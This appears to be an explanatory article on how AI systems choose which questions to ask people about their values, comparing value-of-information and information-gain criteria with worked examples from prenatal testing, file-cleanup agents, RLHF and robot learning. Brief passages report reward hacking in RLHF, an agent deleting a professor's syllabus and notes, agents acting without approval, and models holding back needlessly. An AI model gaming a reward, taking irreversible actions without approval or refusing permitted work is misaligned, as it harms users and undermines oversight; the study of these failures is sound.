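# Querying humans only about value uncertainty that would change an AI system's decisions

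## Why an AI system must choose which questions to ask about values

An AI system that acts for a person needs to know something about what that person values, and one way to find out is to ask. Decision theorists and computer scientists call this preference elicitation. A query is a single question about the person's values, such as which of two outcomes they would rather have. People will answer only a limited number of queries, so the system has to pick a few from a very large number of possible ones. It can pick the ones that teach it most about the person's values in general, or only the ones whose answers could change what it does. These two policies often lead to different questions, and the difference matters most when the system can ask only a few and its mistakes would be serious.

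### Why nobody can ask about everything

A medical decision shows how quickly the number of questions can grow. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied how a computer system could advise pregnant women on prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. In their model, a woman can have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. Later, she decides whether to end the pregnancy.

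The right advice depends on how she feels about each possible outcome. Chajewska and colleagues described an outcome by five attributes: which test she has, whether the fetus has the condition, whether she loses the pregnancy, whether she knows the fetus's status, and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. After they removed combinations that were impossible, extremely unlikely or absent from medical practice, more than 70 outcomes remained.

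Putting a number on even one of these outcomes takes several questions. The traditional method, the standard gamble, assigns the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. An interviewer asks the woman to choose between some outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The *p* at which she has no preference between the two is her value for that outcome. In a typical medical version, the patient imagines a condition that limits her activities and a one-dose drug that cures it with some probability and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer varies the probability until she changes her answer. At five questions per outcome, 70 outcomes would take 350 questions. Few patients would answer that many, and people make mistakes when they are tired.

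The questions are also hard to answer. Chajewska and colleagues note that people need training before they can answer them, and that many still contradict themselves afterwards. Different elicitation methods produce very different values for the same person, and the order in which the interviewer steps through the probabilities affects the result. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is the point the standard gamble is meant to find.

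In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a more recent study of inconsistency, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, in shuffled layouts that made earlier answers hard to remember. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several factors in their favour. Some participants seem to have answered partly at random, perhaps because their attention wandered. Others moved over time towards simpler rules based on fewer factors. An AI system that asks only once cannot tell a partly random answer from a change in how the person decides, and asking again uses up another question.

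Clinicians have often skipped the questions and assumed that everyone has the same values. One result was the blanket recommendation of prenatal testing for all women over 35. Such a rule suits few people well, because the best choice in the prenatal model depended heavily on the woman's attitude towards miscarriage and towards having a child with Down's syndrome. A milder shortcut is to assume that her preferences have a particular structure. If her overall value for an outcome is a sum of smaller pieces, each depending on only some of the five attributes, then 27 numbers describe her preferences. This reduces the number of questions, but 27 rounds of gambles is still a long interview.

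### The parts of a querying system

A system that cannot learn a person's values completely has to act on partial knowledge, so it needs a way to represent what it does not know. Most work on querying uses the same few parts, which a small example can show. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as editing files or sending email) to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent could move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The numbers that follow are invented.

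A reward function, which decision theorists call a utility function, is a numerical model of how good each outcome is for the person. The agent does not know the user's reward function, so it assigns a probability to each of several candidates. Its probabilities before it asks any questions are called its prior. Suppose the agent's prior is 70% that the user is "tidy" and prefers permanent deletion to the Trash by 1 unit of reward, and 30% that the user is "cautious" and prefers the Trash by 2 units. In practice, a prior can come from data about similar people. For example, Chajewska and colleagues estimated theirs from values that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women.

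The agent also needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. When the reward function is uncertain, the policy with the highest expected reward is the one that does best under the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions. Here permanent deletion narrowly beats moving the files to the Trash, by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 units, so the agent would delete the files permanently if it asked nothing.

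Now suppose the agent asks whether the user would rather have the files gone or recoverable. To learn from the reply it needs an answer model, which states how likely each answer is under each candidate reward function. Chajewska and colleagues took answers at face value: if a woman said that she preferred an outcome to a gamble, the system ruled out every reward function that disagreed. The kidney results suggest that this is too trusting. The usual choice today is the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for mistakes. It gives the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option A over option B as

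$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two options are equally good, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. An advantage of 1 unit raises the probability of choosing the better option to 73%, and an advantage of 3 units raises it to 95%. Under this model, most errors occur on close calls, which fits what Keswani and colleagues found. Researchers often multiply the difference in reward by a number, β, which is large for people who answer carefully and near zero for people who answer at random. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the value of every outcome would change no answer. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of reward.

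The agent then combines its prior with the answer by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid r)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\text{answer} \mid r')\, P(r')}$$

The agent's updated probabilities after an answer are called the posterior. A cautious user would answer "recoverable" 88% of the time, and a tidy user 27% of the time. If the answer is "recoverable", the probability that the user is cautious rises from 30% to about 58%. Moving the files to the Trash is then better than deleting them by about 0.75 units, so the agent changes its plan. If the answer is "gone", the probability that the user is cautious falls to about 7%, and the agent deletes the files as it had planned. The agent uses the posterior as its prior for the next query.

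*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that human errors are not just random noise around a true preference. People respond to how a question is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains, and the Bradley–Terry model captures neither effect. The paper also argues that people construct many preferences from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. It concludes that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Clearing out a folder probably qualifies. Prenatal testing is a harder case, since a woman may have no settled view of how much risk of miscarriage she would accept in order to know the result. Most methods for choosing queries assume a reward function, so choosing better queries does not remove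 this problem.

### Knowing a person's values, or knowing enough to act

Suppose the same agent has no idea whether the user prefers files sorted by name or by date, and could ask about that instead. A clear answer would remove more uncertainty about the user's values than an answer about deletion could, because the agent already leans towards one answer on deletion. But nobody has asked the agent to sort anything, so the user's answer wouldn't change what it does with the files.

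Whether the sorting question is a good one depends on why the system is asking. Researchers in active reward learning generally want to know the person's values as well as possible, so they commonly score queries by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. In decision-theoretic elicitation, a line of work that has grown since Chajewska and colleagues' 2000 paper, researchers want to know enough to act well and score a query by how much they expect its answer to improve the decision.

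An acquisition rule is a formula that scores possible queries. A generic criterion rewards any reduction in uncertainty about values, while a targeted criterion rewards only reductions that bear on a stated decision or behaviour. If questions were free and unlimited and the answers reliable, the choice of criterion would matter little, because the system could learn the whole reward function and make any decision well. With only three questions, a system using a generic criterion might ask one about sorting, whether or not the answer bears on the decision.

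Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that information gain ignores how an answer affects the task, so it can score a question highly even when the answer tells the agent nothing relevant. They add that it leaves out the burden a question places on the user. How much this matters depends on what the system counts as uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a method that values a question by how far the answer shifts the model's probability towards the user's true goal. If the possible goals are the things the user might have meant by one request, most of the uncertainty affects what the agent should do, so scoring questions by information gain or by their effect on the task should often give similar results. The results differ when the possible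 goals describe the person's values more broadly.

Human feedback is expensive, so researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, have reason to avoid wasted questions. But a wrong guess can do real damage. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It advises the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In a similar real case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes. But few agent actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the share at 0.8%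 of about a million actions sampled from the company's public programming interface. If preventing irreversible mistakes were the only reason to ask, an agent that asked before every action would be asking needlessly nearly all the time.

### Where people answer queries today

Most large-scale querying happens while developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. Developers fit a reward function to many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, by finding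 the function that makes the observed choices most probable. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well on this function, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The comparisons come from many people who may disagree, and they shape how the model responds to everyone. Developers can cut the cost by having another AI model make some of the comparisons, though many still use human judgements as an anchor. Liu and colleagues choose comparisons with the generic aim of learning as much as possible about the reward function from a limited budget. But their discussion of reward hacking gives a reason to aim more narrowly. Training pushes the language model towards the responses that the learned reward function rates highest, including some that people would rate poorly. A reward function that is accurate on average can therefore still do harm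 if its errors fall among those responses.

Deployed agents question a different kind of respondent, the user whose task they are doing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, explain that requests leave things out, so an agent must either act on incomplete information or interrupt the user, who then has to spend effort replying. Timing matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier studies of people at work in which badly timed interruptions affected their performance and took time to recover from.

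Anthropic has published figures on why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns that Claude classified. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). The agent also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). These are at least partly queries about what the user wants. The agent's requests for diagnostic information or test results (21%) and for missing passwords or access (12%) are not, and the answers may be essential to the task without revealing anything about the user's values.

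AI agents sometimes act without needed approval and sometimes hold back unnecessarily. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted failures that users had described on Reddit, including cases where agents took consequential actions without approval. The posts cannot show how common such cases are, because people are more likely to post about a lost file than about a pointless interruption. For a more direct test, Pochampally gave ten models the same situations in two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other, it had to carry out the task itself with simulated tools. When judging, the models chose to go ahead in 20–59% of the cases where most human annotators would have held back, and held back in 19–29% of the cases where most annotators would have gone ahead, depending on the model. All ten asked the user less often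 when they were doing the task, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

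## How much an answer is worth to a decision

An agent deciding whether to ask a question has to weigh how much the answer might improve its decision against the trouble that asking causes the user. The usual measure of the benefit is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain in decision quality from seeing an answer before acting. Papers on preference elicitation mostly call it the expected value of information, or EVOI. The idea comes from statistics, where the question was how much data to collect. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. Chajewska and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*, for the measure they used to choose questions about a person's values.

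### Putting a number on a question

Suppose an agent has to do something with a user's old files. Deleting them is worth 10 units if the user doesn't need them and −1000 if the user does. Archiving them is worth 8 either way. The agent puts the chance that the user needs them at 0.001. (These numbers are invented too.)

The first step is to work out what the agent can expect if it acts now. Write *b* for its current beliefs and EU(*a*, *b*) for the expected reward of action *a* under those beliefs. The value of acting now is the expected reward of the best available action:

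$$V(b) = \max_a EU(a, b)$$

Deleting the files has an expected reward of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = 8.99. Archiving them gives 8. So *V*(*b*) is 8.99, and an agent that asked nothing would delete the files.

Next, suppose the agent can ask whether the user needs the files, and the user always answers correctly. If the answer is no, the agent deletes the files and gets 10. If the answer is yes, it archives them and gets 8. The agent doesn't know which answer it will hear, so it weights the two results by their probabilities: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 8 = 9.998. That is 1.008 more than it expects from acting now, and this difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the gain from an answer that removes all uncertainty.

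Real users make mistakes. Perhaps this one confuses the folder with another and answers correctly only 90% of the time, whether or not they need the files. The agent then has to work through both answers again:

- The user says no with probability 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.8992. The chance that they need the files falls to about 0.0001, and deleting them is now worth about 9.89.
- The user says yes with probability 0.1008. The chance that they need the files rises to only about 0.009, because a "yes" is still far more likely to be a mistake than the truth. But that is enough to change the decision. Deleting is now worth 0.98, so the agent archives the files and gets 8.

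The weighted average is 0.8992 × 9.89 + 0.1008 × 8, or about 9.70, which makes the EVSI about 0.71. In general, if *b<sub>y</sub>* stands for the agent's beliefs after answer *y* to question *q*,

$$\text{EVSI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The last step is to subtract the cost of asking. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives every question a cost that covers the mental effort and time needed to answer it, and counts the question as worthwhile if its EVSI exceeds that cost. If this question's cost to the user is 0.5 units, the agent should ask. If the cost is 0.8, the agent should delete the files without asking, even though a perfectly reliable answer would have been worth more than 0.8.

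The agent could also ask whether the user prefers photographs of the sea or of mountains. Whatever the user says, deleting the files is still worth 8.99 and archiving them is still worth 8. The best option is worth 8.99 on average over the answers, the same as before, so the EVSI is 0 however unsure the agent is about the user's taste.

### Why a free answer is never worth less than nothing

There is another way to write the EVSI that makes its main properties easy to see. Let *a*₀ be the action the agent would take without asking. Before the agent asks, the expected reward of *a*₀ is equal to the average of its expected rewards after each possible answer. So the formula becomes

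$$\text{EVSI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\big[\max_a EU(a, b_y) - EU(a_0, b_y)\big]$$

The bracket compares the best action after an answer with the agent's original plan. It is never negative, because the agent can always stick to that plan, and it is zero if the plan is still best. So a free question has an EVSI of zero if no answer would change the agent's choice, and a positive EVSI if at least one possible answer would make another action strictly better.

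In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms proves the same result by comparing the order of averaging and maximizing. An agent that asks first can pick a different action for each answer, while one that acts now must pick a single action for all the answers it might have heard, and an average of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of an average. Skyrms points out that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the result in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s and Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954, both before the 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good that philosophers often credit.

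The result also explains why EVPI is an upper limit. If the agent learns the truth after hearing an unreliable answer, the truth is still free information and can't be worth less than zero, so the answer can't have been worth more than learning the truth outright. In the file example, the 1.008 units of EVPI split into 0.71 from the user's answer and 0.30 that the truth would still add. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, recommends estimating EVPI even when the available measurements are far from perfect. The agent can use EVPI as a quick test. If interrupting the user loses more than 1.008 units, no question about the files is worth asking, and the agent doesn't need to estimate how reliable the user is. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes EVPI as the loss from having to decide before the truth is known.

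The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a particular answer can still make things worse, for example if the user wrongly says yes and the agent archives files that it could have deleted. For the guarantee to hold, Skyrms says, the agent must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, and asking must not change the thing the question is about. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it's dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add that the guarantee can fail in games, where one party's actions can affect the probabilities of the states that matter to that party.

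The condition on asking is the problematic one for questions about values. If people construct some of their preferences when a choice comes up, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, a question may change the user's values as well as reveal them. London and Mohseni think this kind of change is usually an improvement, and prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's own values has positive expected utility. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and at first neither sees any advantage in sharing it over fighting for it. Then they work out that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits both. EVSI would leave out this benefit if nobody had already listed that division as an option, because the formula only compares listed actions.

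### What makes one answer worth more than another

A question has value only if an answer could change the decision. To calculate how much value, the second formula multiplies the probability of each answer by how much better the new action is than the old plan. The table shows both factors for the old files, with users who answer with different reliability.

| How often the user answers correctly | Chance that the agent archives instead of deleting | Average gain when it does | EVSI |
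|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,008 | 1.008 |
| 90% | 10.1% | 7.0 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 20.1% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 30.0% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0% | – | 0 |

On its own, the chance that an answer will change the agent's decision is a poor guide to the answer's value. As the user becomes less reliable, the answer at first changes the decision more often but is worth less, because most of the extra changes are false alarms that each lose 2 units. A perfect answer is worth the most even though it changes the decision only once in a thousand times, because each change saves 1,008 units.

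The value drops to zero in the last row because archiving is better than deleting only if the chance that the user needs the files is above a threshold of about 0.2%. When the user is right 60% of the time, a "yes" raises the chance from 0.1% to only 0.15%, so the agent deletes the files whatever the user says. The user would have to be right more than about 66% of the time for the answer to change the decision. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) gives the general rule that, in a choice between two actions, evidence is worth nothing if every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of the threshold. For more than two options, *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) describes two ways that evidence can change the choice: an option that looked worse overtakes the current favourite, or the favourite turns out worse than the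 runner-up.

The value of an answer also depends on the agent's starting belief. *The Value of Information* (Methods Blog, 2015), an explainer for ecologists, lists this first among the things that determine the value of information, because the more we know already, the less there is to gain. If the agent put the chance that the user needs the files at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, even a perfect answer would be worth only 0.1 units, and that score would be wrong if the lower probability were wrong.

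The same formula applies to the Downloads folder question, where the agent didn't know whether the user was tidy or cautious. There was a 45% chance that the user would answer "recoverable", and after that answer the Trash was better than permanent deletion by 0.75 units. The EVSI is therefore 0.45 × 0.75, or about 0.34, out of an EVPI of 0.6. This answer is worth about half as much as the 90%-reliable answer about the old files, though it is much more likely to change what the agent does.

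Resolving a large uncertainty can also be worth very little. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) model how halving fine-particle pollution from transport would affect the number of strokes. Their 95% interval runs from 118 to 806 strokes averted per year. Suppose a government will adopt the policy if it expects to avert more than some minimum number per year. Further research would almost never change the decision if that minimum is 50, but might well change it if the minimum is 400, although the uncertainty about strokes is the same.

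### Choosing questions about prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues built this calculation into a system for the prenatal-testing decision. A policy here is a plan for which test to have, if any, and what to do after each possible result. The system starts with a prior over women's reward functions and repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best policy under its current beliefs.
2. It estimates how much the woman would lose, on average, if it recommended that policy now. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, it stops and makes the recommendation.
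3. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest EVSI.
4. It updates its beliefs on her answer and goes back to the first step.

Each question is a standard gamble about one outcome at one probability *p*, and the person's answer shows whether her value for that outcome is above or below *p*. A traditional interviewer would keep changing *p* until the person was indifferent. This system usually moves on to a different outcome, because a rough estimate of her value is often enough to make the decision.

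Because *p* can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible questions about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the system only needs to consider a few of them. If her value for one outcome rises from 0 to 1 while her values for all the others stay at their averages, the expected reward of each policy follows a straight line. The line is steep if the policy often leads to that outcome and flat if it never does. At each point the best policy is the one with the highest line, so it can switch only where two lines cross.

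The best question is always at one of these crossings. Suppose the lines for policies A and B cross at 0.5, but the system asks whether her value is above or below 0.6, and would recommend A if it is below and B if it is above. A woman whose value is 0.55 would then get A, although B is better for her. If the system asks about 0.5 instead, everyone between 0.5 and 0.6 gets B, which is better for them, and no other recommendation changes. The system may also find policies that are better than A or B for the two new groups, which would add to the gain. So a question at 0.5 is at least as good as one at 0.6.

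Chajewska and colleagues show that, for any one outcome, the number of policies that could be best is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, the diagram of all the choices and chance events. The number of questions to check grows in proportion, so the search is manageable even though the total number of policies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

The basic proof assumes that a woman's values for different outcomes are independent. This is unlikely to be true, because her values for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down's syndrome, for instance, will probably be related. When values are related, the system chooses its questions using a bell-shaped approximation of its beliefs, but still applies the stopping rule to the exact beliefs. An error in the approximation might lead to a less useful question, but it wouldn't by itself make the system stop too early.

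### How many questions it needed

Chajewska and colleagues tested the system on the 51 women in their data. They estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women, tested the system on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on everyone. They repeated this for every maternal age in the model, because the risk of a chromosomal abnormality rises with age.

The system asked 2.3–3.9 questions on average with a loose stopping threshold, depending on the woman's age, and 5.9–9.0 with a tighter threshold of 0.02. It never asked more than 16. A full interview with five questions for every outcome would take more than 350.

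The recommendations were usually close to the best ones. On the standard gamble's scale from 0 to 1, the average loss after the last question was 0.01–0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.001–0.015 with the tight one. The largest loss for any one woman was 0.28 with the loose threshold and 0.087 with the tight one, so the few extra questions under the tight threshold reduced the worst loss by much more than the average loss. The system usually overestimated how much a woman would lose, so it tended to ask too many questions.

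The questions were also easier than the traditional ones because most were well away from the point of indifference. The first was 0.41 away on average, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. The average distance over 20 questions was 0.21, so the questions didn't keep getting harder.

These results show that a good decision can need far less information than a full description of someone's values, but they don't show how well the system would work in a clinic. The test took its answers from values the women had already given, so nobody got tired, misunderstood a gamble or contradicted herself. The sample of 51 women was also too small to learn how values for different outcomes are related, and the reported results treat them as independent. Chajewska and colleagues suggest including each question's difficulty in the calculation. For instance, a second question in a row about the same outcome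 should be easier because the woman already has that outcome in mind.

### When to stop asking

The prenatal system estimates its expected loss by drawing many reward functions at random from its current beliefs. For each one, it finds the best policy and calculates how much worse its current recommendation would be. The average of these shortfalls estimates the EVPI for everything the system still doesn't know about the woman's values. So the system stops asking questions when it expects that knowing her values completely would improve its recommendation very little.

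Boutilier's comparison of value and cost suggests another rule: stop when no remaining question is worth asking. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, also suggest using EVSI to decide when to finish. This rule can disagree with one based on a loss threshold. In the example of the old files, suppose the user, who is right 90% of the time, says they don't need them. The expected loss from deleting the files is now about 0.11 units. Asking again would be pointless, because even if the user then said they did need the files, the two answers would cancel out, the chance that they need them would return to 0.001, and the agent would still delete them. With a loss threshold of 0.05, the agent would keep asking, but under a rule based on EVSI it would stop.

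If the user says they do need the files, the agent plans to archive them. Its expected loss rises from 1.008 to about 1.98, because deleting the files would still very probably gain 2 more units than archiving them. Asking again is now worth about 0.88 units, more than the first question was. Both calculations assume that the user's second answer is as independent of the first as a different person's would be. Someone who has confused two folders will probably confuse them again, which makes asking twice worth less.

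The better rule depends on what the designer can specify. To weigh EVSI against the user's time, the designer has to say how much time one unit of decision quality is worth. A loss threshold requires only a judgement about how large a loss is acceptable, but it doesn't account for how tired or annoyed the user is. A rule based on EVSI can also stop too early if it values questions one at a time, since two questions may be valuable only together.

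### Finding the best question among many

The prenatal system had to choose one of two tests or no test, with a limited number of follow-up decisions. Vendrov and colleagues at Google Research wanted to use EVSI in recommender systems that choose from millions of items. A natural question to ask a user is "which of these two do you prefer?", but a million items make about 500 billion pairs. For each pair, the system would have to work out what it would recommend after either answer.

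Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier published a shortcut in 2010 for choosing which two items to ask a user to compare. The system starts with any pair and works out which item it would recommend after each possible choice. Those two recommendations become the new pair. The new question always has at least as high an EVSI as the old one if people answer without mistakes, and can be lower only by a limited amount if they make mistakes. The system repeats this until the pair stops changing, so it ends up asking people to compare items that it might actually recommend to them.

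Vendrov and colleagues' method lets the items in a question vary continuously, as if any combination of features were available. The system adjusts the features step by step to raise the EVSI, then replaces each imaginary item with the nearest real one. The method performed as well as the best existing methods in several domains and could handle much larger catalogues. It can also produce questions that mention only a few features of each item, which people may find easier to answer, especially by voice.

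All this effort goes into predicting what the system would do after each answer. Scoring a question by information gain avoids that step. Vendrov and colleagues say information gain is often easier to compute, but they too object that much of the information may be irrelevant to the decision.

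## Choosing questions that reduce total uncertainty about values

Like information gain, volume removal and D-optimal design are generic criteria that leave the decision out of the calculation, but each measures the reduction in uncertainty differently.

### Information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. If a system with beliefs *b* gives probability *P*(*r*) to each candidate reward function *r*, its entropy in bits is

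$$H(b) = \sum_r P(r) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(r)}$$

A system that considers two reward functions equally likely has 1 bit of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a system that is certain of one has none. In *Utility, informativity and protocols*, a paper on how useful questions are in conversation, van Rooy explains entropy as the expected number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the truth.

The information gain of a question *q* is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

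$$IG(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y)\, H(b_y)$$

The agent that is 70% sure its user is tidy and 30% sure the user is cautious has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If it asks about deletion and the user says "gone", its entropy falls to 0.35 bits. If the user says "recoverable", its entropy rises to 0.98 bits, because the agent had leaned towards "tidy" and is now close to undecided. The average over the two answers is 0.63 bits, so the question's information gain is about 0.25 bits. Van Rooy notes that a single answer can increase uncertainty like this, although the average entropy over all the answers can't be higher than the entropy before the question.

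Information theorists know this quantity as the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. It is symmetric, so the system can also calculate it from its uncertainty about the answer:

$$IG(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

The first term is how unsure the system is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's reward function, so it measures how much the answer depends on chance. For the question about deletion, the two terms are 0.993 and 0.746 bits, and the difference is again about 0.25 bits.

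*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses information gain to teach robots what people want. The reward functions are weighted sums of features. For a self-driving car, the features are its distance from the middle of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles, and the car must learn the weights. The person watches two short trajectories (sequences of movements) and picks the better one.

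To score a pair of trajectories, the robot needs an answer model and a sample of *M* reward functions drawn from its current beliefs. It works out how likely each answer is under each sampled reward function and combines the results:

$$IG(q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_y \sum_r P(y \mid q, r) \log_2 \frac{M\, P(y \mid q, r)}{\sum_{r'} P(y \mid q, r')}$$

The fraction compares an answer's probability under one reward function with its average probability under all of them. If every reward function makes the same prediction, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the question scores 0. The robot shows the person the pair with the highest score. Unlike with EVSI, the robot never has to run a planner, a program that finds the best policy for a given reward function.

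Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the robot chooses one question at a time. If the person can demonstrate the task, the robot should begin with demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as collecting them afterwards, because the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. In three simulated tasks, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot that had seen none learned from 20 to 35.

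### Why information gain favours easy questions

Before this work, a leading method for choosing robots' questions was volume removal. Imagine all the possible weights as a region with the robot's probability spread over it. An answer rules out some parts of the region and makes others less likely. The score is the amount of probability that the robot expects the answer to remove, before it rescales what is left so that the total is 1 again. This works out as

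$$VR(q) = 1 - \sum_y P(y)^2$$

where *P*(*y*) is the robot's predicted probability of answer *y*. With two options, the score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. That would be a sensible aim if people always knew which option they preferred, since each answer would then eliminate half of the possibilities.

But the robot may also be unable to predict an answer because the person has no preference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. In the Downloads folder example, asking the user to choose between the Trash and the Trash would score 0.5, while asking them to choose between the Trash and permanent deletion would score 0.495. Under information gain, the first question scores zero because the answer depends only on chance.

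Questions with nearly identical options have a similar problem. Suppose a car's owner prefers to merge at some unknown speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. Information gain is highest when the robot can't predict the answer but the person could give it confidently. Maximizing it therefore favors easy questions, without the designer having to add a separate rule.

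Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated environments, with 100 runs in each. Information gain learned the reward function faster in all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes. The researchers also tested both methods on people, with 15 participants for simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and throwing tasks, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned through information gain. The groups were small, and the researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent. Most users wouldn't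 do this ranking.

The robot can also subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and stop when no question has a positive score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the right time to stop if the aim is to maximize information minus the penalty. The designer then has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. This is hard to judge because bits can vary greatly in how much they matter to the user, and some may not matter at all.

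### D-optimal design

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to comparisons between trajectories. Their reward function is also a weighted sum of features, and they describe each comparison by a vector *x*, the features of one trajectory minus the features of the other. The system adds up what its comparisons cover in an information matrix:

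$$V = \lambda I + \sum_x x x^\top$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets how much information the system starts with. The weights that fit the answers well form an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), whose volume shrinks as the determinant of *V* grows. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that maximizes this determinant.

Suppose there are two features, *λ* is 1, and each comparison changes one feature by 1 unit. Two comparisons on the first feature give a determinant of 3 × 1 = 3. One comparison on each gives a larger determinant, 2 × 2 = 4, so the system spreads its questions over everything it doesn't know, whether or not all of it matters.

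This calculation uses only the features of the options, not the person's earlier answers, so the system can choose a whole batch of questions in advance and put them to several people at once. The drawback is that the matrix doesn't reflect how predictable the answers are. A larger difference between the options always raises the determinant, even if the comparison is so one-sided that everyone would answer it the same way. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues allow for this with a worst-case factor in their guarantees.

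Finding the best batch exactly is hard, so their system repeatedly adds the comparison that raises the determinant most. This achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the greatest possible increase in the determinant's logarithm.

### A worthless question worth one bit

The agent with the old files could ask whether the user needs them, or whether the user prefers photographs of the sea or of mountains. Suppose the user answers both questions correctly. The first answer removes all the agent's uncertainty about the files, but there was very little to remove, because the agent already thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the user needed them:

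$$0.001 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.001} + 0.999 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

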